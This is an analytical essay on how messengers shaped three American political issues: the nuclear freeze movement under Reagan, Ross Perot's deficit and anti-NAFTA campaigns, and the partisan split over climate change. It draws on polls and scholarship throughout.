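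Kehler, the first national coordinator, had received a 22-month prison sentence for non-cooperation while active in the War Resisters League. That record made him an unlikely choice, but Wittner describes him as clean-cut, articulate and anxious to keep the campaign in the mainstream. Harold Willens, a millionaire who financed the California campaign, advised Kehler to "scrap the 1960s retreads", a term that also applied to Kehler. The campaign kept its veterans but made them less prominent in public. Its early endorsers included former CIA director William Colby, former defence secretary Clark Clifford, and the scientists Jonas Salk and Carl Sagan.

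The campaign also changed its demands to look more respectable. Willens had the California ballot measure reworded to stress that the United States would verify Soviet compliance. He also removed a call to spend the savings on social needs, because polls suggested it could lose the measure nearly 10% of voters. The measure passed by 52% to 48%, so if those polls were right, it would probably have failed with its original wording.

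### How far the freeze got

The main results, from Wittner, Santese, Maar and Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, were:

| Date | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Passed in 159 of 180 towns |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Rejected, 204–202 |
| September and November 1982 | State referendums | Passed in 9 of 10 states, with about 60% of the vote |
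| 1983 | Average of five national polls | 72% in favour, 20% against |
| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed, with 278 votes in favour |
| November 1983 | Senate | Rejected |
| 1984 | Democratic platform | Included |

The campaign gained attention late, then very quickly. On election night in 1980, Kehler telephoned major news organisations until three in the morning to tell them that towns voting for Ronald Reagan had also voted for a freeze. Almost nobody was interested, but The Nation, a left-wing magazine, ran the story. A Californian named Nick Seidita read it and started a campaign in his state with his wife, Jo.

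National coverage increased sharply only in March 1982, after the Vermont meetings and a freeze resolution that Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced on 10 March. The senators brought the campaign far more publicity than it could have generated alone, but they joined after local activists had shown that the issue was popular. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people attended a disarmament rally in New York, then the largest political demonstration in US history.

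Endorsements also spread from the fringe to the mainstream. By November 1983 the campaign had the support of more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures. The AFL-CIO, the country's main labour federation, declined to back the California measure in 1982 but had endorsed the freeze by October 1983.

Support for the freeze changed much less. The 1983 polling average was almost the same as the average of six polls in 1982, and it matched Gallup's figure from June 1981. The polls worded their questions differently, so small changes between them mean little. Kehler remembers a larger rise, from the low 60s to the high 80s, and a Newsweek poll in March 1982 did find only 60% in favour. Kemper cites research by J. Michael Hogan and Ted Smith showing that Americans' opinions on nuclear weapons scarcely changed between the Second World War and the end of the 1980s.

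The support was also conditional. In a New York Times/CBS poll, 72% favoured a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed when respondents were told that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead. This gave opponents an obvious way to argue against the freeze, and the administration argued that the Soviet Union was ahead.

The campaign won little in policy terms. The House resolution was not binding and covered only weapons for which both countries could agree on terms of verification. The freeze would also lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Kehler guesses that fewer than a hundred of the members who voted for the resolution thought a freeze was a good idea. He thinks the others wanted to please their constituents and expected nothing to come of it.

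### The charge of foreign control

Reagan tried to discredit the campaign by questioning its origins. In October 1982 he told veterans' groups that people who wanted to weaken America had inspired the freeze and were "manipulating honest people". On 11 November he told reporters that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign. Asked for evidence, he cited two Reader's Digest articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the movement. The FBI reached the same conclusion in a report declassified in March 1983. Reagan also claimed that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had proposed the freeze first, in February 1981, but Hatfield's amendment came well over a year earlier.

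This was an unusually strong negative source cue, because opponents were linking a popular idea to the country's main enemy. Yet support hardly moved. Eight of the nine states voting in November 1982 approved the freeze a few weeks after Reagan's October speech, the polls held steady into 1983, and the House passed its resolution six months after the "foreign agents" remark. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, thinks the accusation raised some doubt, but the polls show little sign of it. Kehler did hear city councillors and state legislators repeat the charge, so it may have given existing opponents an argument without creating many new opponents.

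Respectable supporters probably helped the campaign. By late 1982 a voter could associate the freeze with a Republican senator, a former CIA director or a neighbour at a town meeting. The television preacher Jerry Falwell, a leader among religious conservatives, also opposed the freeze and called its supporters "freezeniks" in full-page newspaper advertisements. But a Gallup poll found that evangelical Christians favoured a freeze by more than three to one.

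The freeze is therefore a weak test of what happens when the public associates an issue with the fringe, because the organisers had spent two years preventing that association. It is better evidence that a campaign with fringe origins can survive an attack on those origins once it has other well-known supporters.

### Co-opting the campaign

The administration at first dismissed the American campaign. Early in 1982, a State Department official told Kehler and Forsberg that protest movements were all "flashes in the pan". By that spring, officials had formed an interdepartmental group to oppose the freeze, and they later campaigned against it in states holding referendums.

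White House memos that Maar found in the Reagan Library show staff deciding to oppose a freeze while adopting the campaign's language. On 16 April 1982 Red Cavaney, an official in the public liaison office, advised that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to "totally neutralize" the movement. He recommended working through the media and friendly think tanks, and not deriding supporters, whose beliefs might have a strong moral basis. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, wrote that unless the administration adopted "freeze language", it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement".

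Reagan's public statements changed at about the same time. On 17 April he said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In a speech on 9 May he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. Santese traces this speech to recommendations from the interdepartmental group, which wanted to persuade worried Americans that Reagan shared their concern.

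Other advisers preferred to split the coalition. An anonymous memo from December 1982 proposed using abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who opposed it but were also criticising the arms race. In Congress, conservatives offered a "freeze" that would begin only after both sides had made major reductions. Activists called it the "phony freeze". Politicians could vote for this version, tell constituents they supported a freeze, and continue to fund new missiles.

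The memos are good evidence of what the staff intended, because the staff wrote them privately and had no reason to exaggerate the campaign's importance to the public. They don't show whether the strategy worked. They suggest that Reagan's advisers had given up on persuading people that the arms race was safe, and were competing over who had the better plan for ending it.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

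On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a system that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. He said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics called it "Star Wars" and doubted it could work.

SDI offered people who feared nuclear war a remedy that did not require trusting the Soviet Union. Kehler at first found the idea laughable. At the 1984 Republican convention he watched a film promoting SDI and assumed the presenter had brought the wrong one, because most of it repeated the campaign's own argument that the arms race would end in destruction. Santese points out that SDI was also hard to mobilise people against because it was only a research project.

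It is uncertain how far Reagan's staff designed SDI to defeat the freeze. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller recommended the technology to Reagan partly as "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. But according to Peterson, as early as 1945 Reagan belonged to a group that favoured abolishing atomic weapons, so he may have believed what he said, even if he chose when to say it for political reasons.

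The House still passed the freeze six weeks after the announcement, whose effect seems to have been slower. Voters could now support Reagan and feel they were also supporting an end to the nuclear threat. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters turned to SDI instead. By then, other things were also hurting the campaign, such as a rapid fall in media coverage and the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made agreements with Moscow look less attractive.

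### The dispute over results

Wittner credits the campaign with a large part in changing Reagan's policy. The best evidence is a remark Reagan made to his secretary of state, George Shultz, in autumn 1983. If "arms control remains an issue", Reagan said, perhaps he should meet the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The condition shows him connecting a change of policy with public pressure. Wittner also cites Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements. But Gorbachev said this in an interview with an American newspaper, and he had an obvious reason to flatter Western peace activists.

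In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which removed a whole class of missiles from Europe. The American campaign deserves less credit for this treaty than for Reagan's change of tone. The treaty closely resembled the "zero option", which Reagan had proposed in November 1981. Santese notes that the administration was then worried mainly about protests in Europe and expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Protesters in Bonn and Amsterdam therefore probably influenced the terms more than voters in Vermont did, and Gorbachev's willingness to accept those terms mattered more than either group. Kemper takes a middle position, crediting the freeze campaign, the political opposition and the negotiators with helping to make the treaty possible.

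Peterson argues that Wittner gives the movement too much credit, and that it had lost its force before Reagan's re-election campaign. Kehler disagrees and says the freeze campaign had more money and more local groups than ever going into the 1984 election. Both could be right, since an organisation can keep growing after journalists and politicians lose interest in it. Reagan's 49-state win over Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, is weak evidence of what voters thought of the freeze. Western Massachusetts had voted for both Reagan and a freeze in 1980, and Kehler complains that Mondale endorsed the freeze in private meetings but "minced words" in front of general audiences. Kemper writes that the freeze campaign had used up its money and volunteers by the end of 1984. It later merged with an older group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy.

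Martin blames the campaign's politeness. He argues that without a militant wing willing to take direct action, nobody pushed politicians into making concessions to the moderates, so politicians could satisfy the campaign with words. The experiments on radical flanks give this only limited support. In them, radicals could make moderates more popular, but the freeze was already popular and lacked influence over officials. The European comparison doesn't help Martin's argument much either. Women camped outside the Greenham Common air base in England blockaded it repeatedly from 1982, and NATO still deployed its new missiles in Europe.

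Kehler, by contrast, thinks the campaign began to lose control of the issue when it broke the freeze into "bite-sized pieces" that members of Congress might accept. Lobbyists have to bargain, but somebody else needs to keep demanding the full freeze, which a campaign could do without blocking roads.

The campaign's influence may also have contributed to its decline. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements against nuclear weapons shrink when governments appear able to manage the danger, even if they have not solved the problem. Since officials rarely admit to giving in to protesters, he recommends looking for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests. Reagan's statements in spring 1982 meet this test fairly well, given the timing and the memos. The arms reductions after 1985 do not, because Gorbachev's arrival is an obvious alternative explanation.

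### Did Reagan create the demand?

Perhaps Reagan frightened people into supporting a freeze, and the organisers hardly mattered. He increased military spending sharply, and in October 1981 he said that a nuclear war might stay limited to Europe. Kehler recalls a joke that the campaign doubled in size "every time Reagan opens his mouth", and agrees that it was true. Meyer's wider history fits this account, since he finds that changes in politics and policy explain when such movements grow better than activists' tactics do. The recession of 1981–82 may also have helped the campaign by making extra weapons spending harder to defend.

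The dates rule out the simplest version of this argument. Forsberg's group published its proposal in April 1980, and the Massachusetts towns voted on the day the country elected Reagan. Fear of nuclear war was already rising under Jimmy Carter, who had supported the MX and agreed to put new missiles in Europe. By June 1981, before Reagan's remark about a limited war, most Americans favoured a halt.

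Reagan's policies are a much better explanation for the sudden growth in attention during 1982. But alarmed voters could have demanded many other things, such as ratifying SALT II or cancelling the MX missile. They rallied behind a mutual freeze because activists had already written a short proposal, tested it at the ballot box and set up groups people could join. In Kingdon's terms, Reagan opened the policy window and the activists had a proposal ready.

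## Ross Perot, the budget deficit and NAFTA

For seven years before Ross Perot ran for president, Congress had been passing laws to reduce the federal deficit. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set deficit limits that fell each year and required automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded them. Congress soon loosened the limits. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush accepted a package of tax increases and spending controls, which broke his promise of "no new taxes" and divided his party.

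The deficit also had a respectable champion at the start of the 1992 campaign in Paul Tsongas, a former senator from Massachusetts who made it a main theme of his bid for the Democratic nomination. He won the New Hampshire primary two days before Perot said on television that he might run, and left the race in March. In a survey of people who had telephoned Perot's campaign, 49% preferred Tsongas for the Democratic nomination and 22% preferred Bill Clinton, according to *A Report of the 1992 Presidential Election*. The report suggests that some of them may have needed a new candidate once Tsongas withdrew.

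Among callers with an opinion, 83% supported a constitutional amendment requiring a balanced budget, compared with 90% of people who had attended Republican caucuses (local meetings where party members choose delegates) and 54% of those who had attended Democratic ones. Perot's cause was therefore at least as popular among Republican activists as among his own.

### What moved Perot's voters

Perot gave the deficit a much larger audience than Tsongas had. He bought half-hour slots on national television and explained the budget with cardboard charts. It is less clear how many people voted for him because of the deficit.

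Alvarez and Nagler (1995), in *Economics, Issues and the Perot Candidacy*, analysed the choices of 909 voters in a national election survey. They found little support for the popular idea that Perot's voters were simply angry. People who wanted term limits for politicians were no more likely to vote for him than people who did not, and those who thought the economy had got worse went overwhelmingly to Clinton. Alvarez and Nagler conclude that the issue that worked for Perot was the deficit. They estimated how a typical independent voter's choice would change if she came to see the deficit as one of the country's three most important problems:

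| Candidate | Deficit not among her top three problems | Deficit among her top three problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bush | 39% | 22% |
| Clinton | 33% | 40% |
| Perot | 28% | 38% |

Concern about the deficit hurt Bush, but it helped Clinton nearly as much as it helped Perot. In the survey's raw figures, about 40% of Perot's voters named the deficit among their top three problems, compared with about 30% of people who voted for Bush or Clinton. A politician who took Perot's 19% of the vote as a demand for a balanced budget would have misread most of his supporters.

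Researchers disagree about which party lost more votes to Perot. Alvarez and Nagler estimate that his supporters would otherwise have split almost evenly, which made them more favourable to Bush than other voters were. Lacy and Burden (1999), in *The Vote-Stealing and Turnout Effects of Ross Perot*, also allowed for supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home. They estimate that Perot raised turnout by nearly three percentage points and took more votes from Clinton than from Bush, cutting Clinton's lead by seven points. Their model leaves out opinions on the deficit, so it does not test the finding about Perot's main issue. Niskanen, in *A Vote for Perot Was a Vote for the Status Quo*, writes that Perot's voters resembled the whole electorate more than they resembled Republicans. On any of these accounts, neither party could count on winning them back.

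### The dynamic of third parties

Rapoport and Stone use the term "dynamic of third parties" for the way major parties absorb a successful newcomer's voters. The major parties' bid for these voters resembles accommodation in Europe, but Rapoport and Stone also expect the new supporters to change the party they join.

The historian Richard Hofstadter wrote that third parties are like bees, which sting and then die. The Populists, for example, won about 8.5% of the vote in 1892 on a programme that included coining more silver, which would have eased farmers' debts. In 1896 the Democrats took up silver, the Populists endorsed the Democratic candidate, and the Populist party never recovered.

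Rapoport and Stone had an unusual opportunity to watch the process in Perot's case. Denison recounts that in the summer of 1992 Perot's headquarters gave them a list of more than 500,000 people who had called a toll-free number about volunteering. They surveyed a random sample and contacted the same people again after the elections of 1994, 1996 and 2000. The first survey drew 1,353 usable replies, a 72% response rate, and about four in five respondents went on to do something for Perot's campaign.

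The Republicans made their bid in September 1994 with the Contract with America, a list of measures that their House candidates promised to bring to a vote. It included a balanced-budget amendment and term limits, which 89% of the callers supported, but offered nothing to people who wanted to restrict imports.

The callers did move towards the Republicans:

| | 1992 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for a Republican House candidate | 10% | 31% |
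| Worked for a Democratic House candidate | 12% | 21% |
| Voted for a Democratic House candidate | 54% | 37% |

People who had attended the major parties' caucuses showed no comparable shift. Rapoport and Stone take this as evidence that the Republicans gained from Perot's movement in particular. But committed party members rarely change sides, which weakens the comparison. Independents across the country also turned to the Republicans that year, as voters often turn against the president's party at a midterm election. Perot had also asked his followers to give the Republicans a chance, so they may have followed his advice and paid little attention to the Contract.

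*The Perot movement and the "unanticipated" Republican revolution*, a study of House districts, also finds that Perot's supporters helped the Republicans win in 1994, but it estimates that they had already voted overwhelmingly for Republican House candidates in 1992. The callers had not voted that way, but they were more politically active than the average Perot voter. If the district estimates are right, the Republicans kept many of Perot's voters and had far fewer to win over.

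Perot ran again in 1996 for his new Reform Party and won 8.4%. Rapoport and Stone's *The Reform Party in 1996* compares 1,470 of the party's contributors with contributors to the major parties. Some 68% of Reform contributors were willing both to cut programmes and to raise taxes to reduce the deficit, but so were 63% of Republican contributors and 35% of Democratic ones. Reform contributors still stood apart on import limits, which they strongly favoured, while contributors to both major parties were close to neutral. Only about a fifth of those who had been active for Perot in 1992 were still active for him.

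The 1996 figures fit the theory well, since Perot had lost the deficit issue after a major party campaigned on it but kept NAFTA, which neither party had wanted as an issue. But Republican activists already favoured a balanced budget in 1992, so the similarity on the deficit doesn't prove that Perot's supporters changed the activists' minds.

Rapoport and Stone claim only that the Republican Party ended up closer to Perot's positions than it would have been without his supporters. They concede that religious conservatives may have influenced the party more. Denison doubts that the effect on policy lasted, pointing out that the party was running large deficits again by the middle of the next decade. Denison thinks the Republicans took Perot's voters and some of his language but little of his programme, which would make this a case of co-optation.

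### Attention to the deficit after 1992

The main political events and the available polls on the deficit fit together like this:

| Date | Event | Who named the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| November 1992 | Perot wins 18.9% of the vote | 21% of voters, as an issue that mattered most to their choice |
| August 1993 | Congress narrowly passes Clinton's deficit-reduction budget | |
| November 1994 | Republicans win both houses of Congress | |
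| November 1995 to January 1996 | Two government shutdowns during a dispute over how to balance the budget | 26% of adults, as the country's most important problem (January) |
| November 1996 | Perot wins 8.4% | |
| August 1997 | Clinton signs an agreement to balance the budget by 2002 | |
| September and October 2009 | The deficit reaches about 10% of GDP after a financial crisis | 9%, then 5% of adults, as the most important problem |

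The 1992 figure comes from an exit poll in KFF's *Health Care Reform and the 1992 Presidential Election* (2005). Voters could choose one or two issues from a list, and 21% chose the deficit, far fewer than chose the economy and jobs (42%) and about as many as chose health care (20%). The later figures, from Gallup's *Ross Perot Redux*, are answers to an open question. Ticking "budget deficit" on a list is much easier than thinking of it unprompted, so attention to the deficit probably rose by more than the five points between 21% and 26%.

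If so, the deficit received more attention when the two major parties were fighting over it than when Perot first campaigned on it. By then, Perot was less popular and the deficit had shrunk to about 2% of GDP. People mentioned the deficit much less in 2009, when it was several times larger. Wlezien's model would suggest that this was because it had to compete with a recession for attention.

None of these figures measures how much attention Perot created. Measuring that would require answers to the same question from just before and just after he entered the race, and a way to separate his effect from that of Tsongas and the recession.

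### Other explanations for the balanced budget

Riedl's estimates suggest that economic growth explains much of the improvement in the budget. The deficit fell from $290 billion in 1992 to $22 billion in 1997, so most of the reduction came before the 1997 agreement could have had any effect. But growth does not explain why Clinton asked Congress to raise taxes in 1993, or why, at the end of the first shutdown, he accepted the Republicans' target of balancing the budget in seven years.

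Clinton's 1993 budget also had the support of Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Greenspan met Clinton in December 1992 and argued that a credible plan to cut the deficit would persuade investors to accept lower long-term interest rates. Clinton then dropped a tax cut he had promised to the middle class. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from nearly 7% around the election to just over 5% the next October, although it was back near 8% a year later. The bond market alone would have given a president good reason to propose much the same budget, even if Perot had never run.

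The bond market is a weaker explanation for the Contract with America, because investors had no interest in its proposal for term limits. Perot's supporters wanted term limits, but so did most other voters, and Republicans had favoured balanced budgets for decades. The Contract shows that Republicans were willing to offer Perot's voters something, but they might have written much the same document without them.

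The Republican majority elected in 1994 is only partly a rival explanation. It forced Clinton to negotiate over a date for balancing the budget, but if Rapoport and Stone are right that Perot's activists helped elect that majority, Perot affected policy partly through it. If the Republicans would have won anyway, Perot deserves much less credit.

Perot probably made an existing issue more rewarding for politicians to pursue. His 19% of the vote gave both parties a good reason to keep talking about the deficit, but Greenspan, a new Congress and a strong economy had more effect on the deficit itself.

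### Perot against NAFTA

Most Americans who had an opinion on NAFTA disliked it before Perot made it his main cause. The Los Angeles Times' *The Dirty Little Trade Secret* reported in September 1992 that polls had consistently found more opponents than supporters for two years. Bush had negotiated the agreement and Clinton supported it with reservations, so Perot was the only major candidate who opposed it outright. He said it would create a "giant sucking sound" as jobs went south to Mexico.

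Perot campaigned against NAFTA almost full-time in 1993. By early November he had held 92 rallies, written a best-selling book and made two half-hour commercials, according to his spokeswoman, quoted in the Roanoke Times. In September, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Setting the Record Straight* described the opposition as led by Perot, along with Pat Buchanan, Jesse Jackson, Ralph Nader and labour and environmental groups.

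Supporters of the agreement attacked Perot by name. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton, Aided by Predecessors, Challenges Perot Over NAFTA* describes how Clinton launched the campaign for NAFTA in September with three former presidents. When one of them, Jimmy Carter, denounced Perot, Clinton and the other two rose to their feet. In early November the White House was roughly 25 votes short in the House of Representatives. It challenged Perot to a debate with Vice President Al Gore, held on CNN's *Larry King Live* on 9 November, eight days before the vote.

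There is good evidence that the White House wanted Perot to be the face of the opposition. Its strategists said one motive for the debate was to embarrass him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rollins Says Key to NAFTA Is Congress, Not TV Debate* (1993). A new poll had shown his unfavourable ratings near their level after he abruptly left the presidential race in July 1992 (he returned in October). Ed Rollins, a Republican strategist who had briefly worked for Perot, told the newspaper that Gore should have debated Richard Gephardt or David Bonior, the second and third most senior Democrats in the House, or Lane Kirkland, head of the AFL-CIO. All three opposed NAFTA, but Rollins thought Democrats did not want to argue with each other in public.

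Perot had done a lot to earn the role, and Gephardt would have attracted a much smaller audience. Rollins also thought the plan would backfire by making Perot prominent again. His memories of the 1992 campaign suggest why the White House took the risk. In D Magazine, he recalls being impressed by Perot but worried by his "paranoia", including Perot's belief that the Republicans were out to get him.

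### The debate and the polls

Gore made the argument partly about who was on each side. He said that every living former president and every Nobel Prize-winning economist supported NAFTA, and Perot replied that such people had caused the country's economic problems. This answer may have pleased Perot's followers, 97% of whom had agreed in 1992 that a few big interests ran the government. Gore also implied that Perot had raised too many false alarms for another warning to mean much, reminding viewers that he had predicted 40,000 American deaths if the United States entered the Gulf War and more than a hundred bank failures if the Democrats won the presidency.

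Perot lost his temper several times in his debate with Gore. According to the encyclopedia article *Gore–Perot debate*, 59% of viewers thought Gore had won and 32% thought Perot had. Simons (1996), in *Judging a policy proposal by the company it keeps*, argues that it was rational for viewers to move towards NAFTA because they found Gore more credible. Few of them could have worked out the effects of a trade agreement for themselves.

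The polls make the debate look less decisive than this suggests:

| When | For | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 1993 | 25% | 36% | Wall Street Journal/NBC News |
| 30 September or 1 October | 42% | 37% | Times-Mirror |
| Just before the debate | 34% | | Poll cited in *Gore–Perot debate* |
| Just after the debate | 57% | | Poll cited in *Gore–Perot debate* |
| Just before the House vote | 42% | 42% | ABC News/Washington Post |

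The jump from 34% to 57% probably describes people who had watched the debate, because the last poll, reported by The Independent, found the public evenly divided about a week later. The first poll's low figure for support is hard to compare with the others because respondents could say that they did not know enough, and 34% chose that option (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The White House (1993) credited the improvement by 1 October to Clinton's speech in September. It had an obvious interest in doing so, but the Times-Mirror poll was taken before the debate, so Gore's performance could not have affected the result.

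The vote depended on a small number of representatives, many of whom had reasons besides the debate to support the agreement. Five previously uncommitted Democrats announced their support hours before the debate began. The White House also offered help to sugar and citrus growers and promised one member a new development bank. Perot's share of the 1992 vote in a district had only a modest effect on how its representative voted. NAFTA would have failed if 17 of its supporters in the House had changed their minds, and either the debate or the favours could have won over that many.

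### Why the two issues fared differently

Perot's standing changed between the two campaigns. When he led the polls in June 1992, politicians had to be careful about offending his supporters. By November 1993 he was unpopular enough to serve as a negative source cue, like the rival candidates in Nicholson's experiments. Any difference between his effect on the deficit debate in 1992 and on the NAFTA debate in 1993 could therefore come from his loss of popularity as well as from the issues themselves.

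Established politicians also had different reasons to discuss Perot on each issue. Those who wanted a smaller deficit could repeat his warning and offer their own plan, so they gained nothing by making him look foolish. On NAFTA, he was an obstacle to a bill that the president and the Republican leadership both wanted and that was already scheduled for a vote. Discrediting him was quicker than persuading the public that trade with Mexico would not cost jobs, and it avoided a public fight with the labour unions that Democrats relied on for electoral support.

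Perot may still have helped the campaign against NAFTA. He gave it money, publicity and large crowds, and it nearly won against the president, most leading economists and much of big business. A campaign led by Gephardt and Kirkland would have been harder to ridicule but might have attracted less attention. There is much stronger evidence that the White House thought Perot was a useful opponent than that his involvement changed the result.

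Neither major party seriously tried to win voters who shared Perot's view of trade. Denison argues that the Gore debate nearly ended the Democrats' chances with Perot's supporters at the next election. Perot's activists moved towards the Republicans, even though Republicans had supplied 132 of the 234 votes for NAFTA. Republican leaders could therefore win them over by supporting a balanced budget and term limits, without changing their position on trade.

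## Climate change from early warnings to partisan division

Unlike Ross Perot, most of the people who first raised climate change held good positions in science or government. The issue still became one of the most divisive in American politics, but only decades after the first warnings. That delay helps separate the effect of a fringe champion from that of a partisan one.

### Early advocates and their standing

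The most likely fringe messenger is Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time. In 1938 he told the Royal Meteorological Society that the world had warmed by about 0.005°C a year for half a century, and that carbon dioxide from burning fuel could explain more than half of the warming. The professionals who discussed his paper were mostly unconvinced. His lack of training may have counted against him, but they also had scientific objections, for example about how heat moves through the atmosphere. Callendar also wasn't warning anybody, because he thought a warmer climate would help northern farmers and hold off the next ice age.

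In 1965 Roger Revelle, a leading oceanographer, led the panel that wrote about carbon dioxide for President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers. The panel warned that by 2000 the build-up might measurably change the climate. It suggested scattering reflective particles over the oceans as a remedy, but did not discuss burning less fuel. No limits on emissions followed, so an excellent messenger with direct access to the president had little more effect on policy than an amateur.

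Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, had no scientific training. In 1979, after coming across a passage about carbon dioxide in a government report on coal, he sought out Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist who had advised Presidents Johnson and Nixon. He had recruited a respected ally first, the strategy recommended under the threshold model. The two men then briefed officials, including President Carter's science adviser, who asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. A committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same central estimate in 2021.

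James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute, told a Senate committee in June 1988 that he was 99% certain the world was warming. Many climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and a few publicly rebuked him. Politicians still responded quickly. George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect during that year's presidential campaign, and governments set up the IPCC later that year with the Reagan administration's support. In 1992 the Senate approved a UN climate treaty without recording individual votes, although the treaty set no binding limits on emissions.

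Hansen's colleagues criticized him, but the issue still advanced, partly because he spoke during a severe drought and a heatwave. Apart from Callendar and Pomerance, the main early advocates were insiders, so their reputations are unlikely to explain the slow progress before 1988.

### The failed forecasts of the 1970s

Environmentalism also had much louder champions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Some magazines and newspapers warned of a new ice age, although far more scientific papers at the time predicted warming than cooling. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade, and lost.

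These failures do not appear to have made people less willing to believe climate scientists. If they had, suspicion should have been high and fairly widespread when global warming first became a public issue, since anyone could see that the famines had not come. Instead, polls show that Republican support for environmental spending rose during the 1980s, after Ehrlich's deadline had passed.

Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) reports that 31% thought so in 1997, with a gap of 10 percentage points between the parties. The overall share reached 48% in 2010, and the partisan gap reached 53 points by 2014. Suspicion grew as the failed forecasts became more distant, mostly in one party.

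Ehrlich's forecasts could still have done harm later, if conservative writers used them to persuade readers who already had other reasons to doubt climate science. The polls alone cannot rule out a small effect of this kind, but an experiment could test for it by reminding some people of the old predictions before they read a climate scientist's warning.

### When the parties divided

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey, which asks whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on the environment. According to The Society Pages, McCright, Xiao and Dunlap analysed the answers from 1974 to 2012 and found that the gap between the parties held steady until 1990, then grew substantially. Heninger (2024), in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, instead reports that the gap had almost closed by 1990. In his account, Democrats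 were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say "too little" in the 1970s, but by 1990 over 70% of both parties wanted to spend more. Over the next two decades, Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support stayed roughly constant.

Opinions on global warming itself divided later. These Gallup figures come from Dunlap and colleagues and, for 2026, from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*:

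| Year | Republicans who say the effects have begun | Democrats who say the effects have begun | Gap | Gap on whether humans are the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 | not asked |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 | 17 |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 | 32 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 | 37 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 | 41 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 | 62 |

The small partisan gap in 1997 is probably the best evidence against the idea that marginal champions harmed the issue. Nearly sixty years after Callendar's paper and nine years after Hansen's testimony, Republicans were still about as likely as Democrats to think the effects of warming had begun.

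Congress divided too. Dunlap and colleagues measure the divide using the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members for their votes. In 1970 Republicans were only modestly less favourable to environmental laws than Democrats, but by 2015 they opposed them almost unanimously. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, finds the same growing divide in scorecards from the 91st Congress to the 114th.

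### Democratic cues and Republican scepticism

One explanation is that Republicans turned against climate science because prominent Democrats had adopted it. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested this by combining nearly 200 opinion polls into two measures of climate scepticism, an annual one covering 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one covering 2001 to 2014. They used software to code news coverage for possible influences on opinion, including messages from each party's leaders, and compared how coverage and scepticism changed over time.

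Changes in climate scepticism correlated with messages from party leaders, particularly Democrats, both among Republican voters and in the public as a whole. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Democratic messages caused a backlash, and their experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online supported this conclusion. Nicholson's experiments on endorsements found a similar backlash.

The experiment is important because the news data alone cannot show what caused the backlash. Democrats talk about climate change most when they are trying to pass a law, which is also when the law's opponents spend most on fighting it. In 2009, for example, a Democratic president and Congress were promoting a bill to limit emissions, conservative groups were campaigning hard against it, and the economy was in a deep recession. The share of Republicans who said the effects of warming had begun fell from 42% to 32%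 in a year. Any of these three things could have contributed to the drop.

Former vice president Al Gore's 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, the best-known Democratic message on climate change, had a less obvious effect. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who said the effects of climate change had begun barely moved, from 45% in March 2006 to 46% a year later and 42% in 2008. The share of Democrats rose from 70% to 76%. If the film widened the gap on this question, it did so mainly by persuading Democrats.

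The president's party also seems to affect public support for environmental spending. Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House* describes Johnson and Schwadel's study of more than 20,000 people's survey answers. Support fell under Democratic presidents, mostly because Republicans changed their answers. Some of this apparent backlash may not reflect changed views about the environment. A Republican who wants moderate spending can reasonably answer "too little" under Reagan and "enough" under Clinton.

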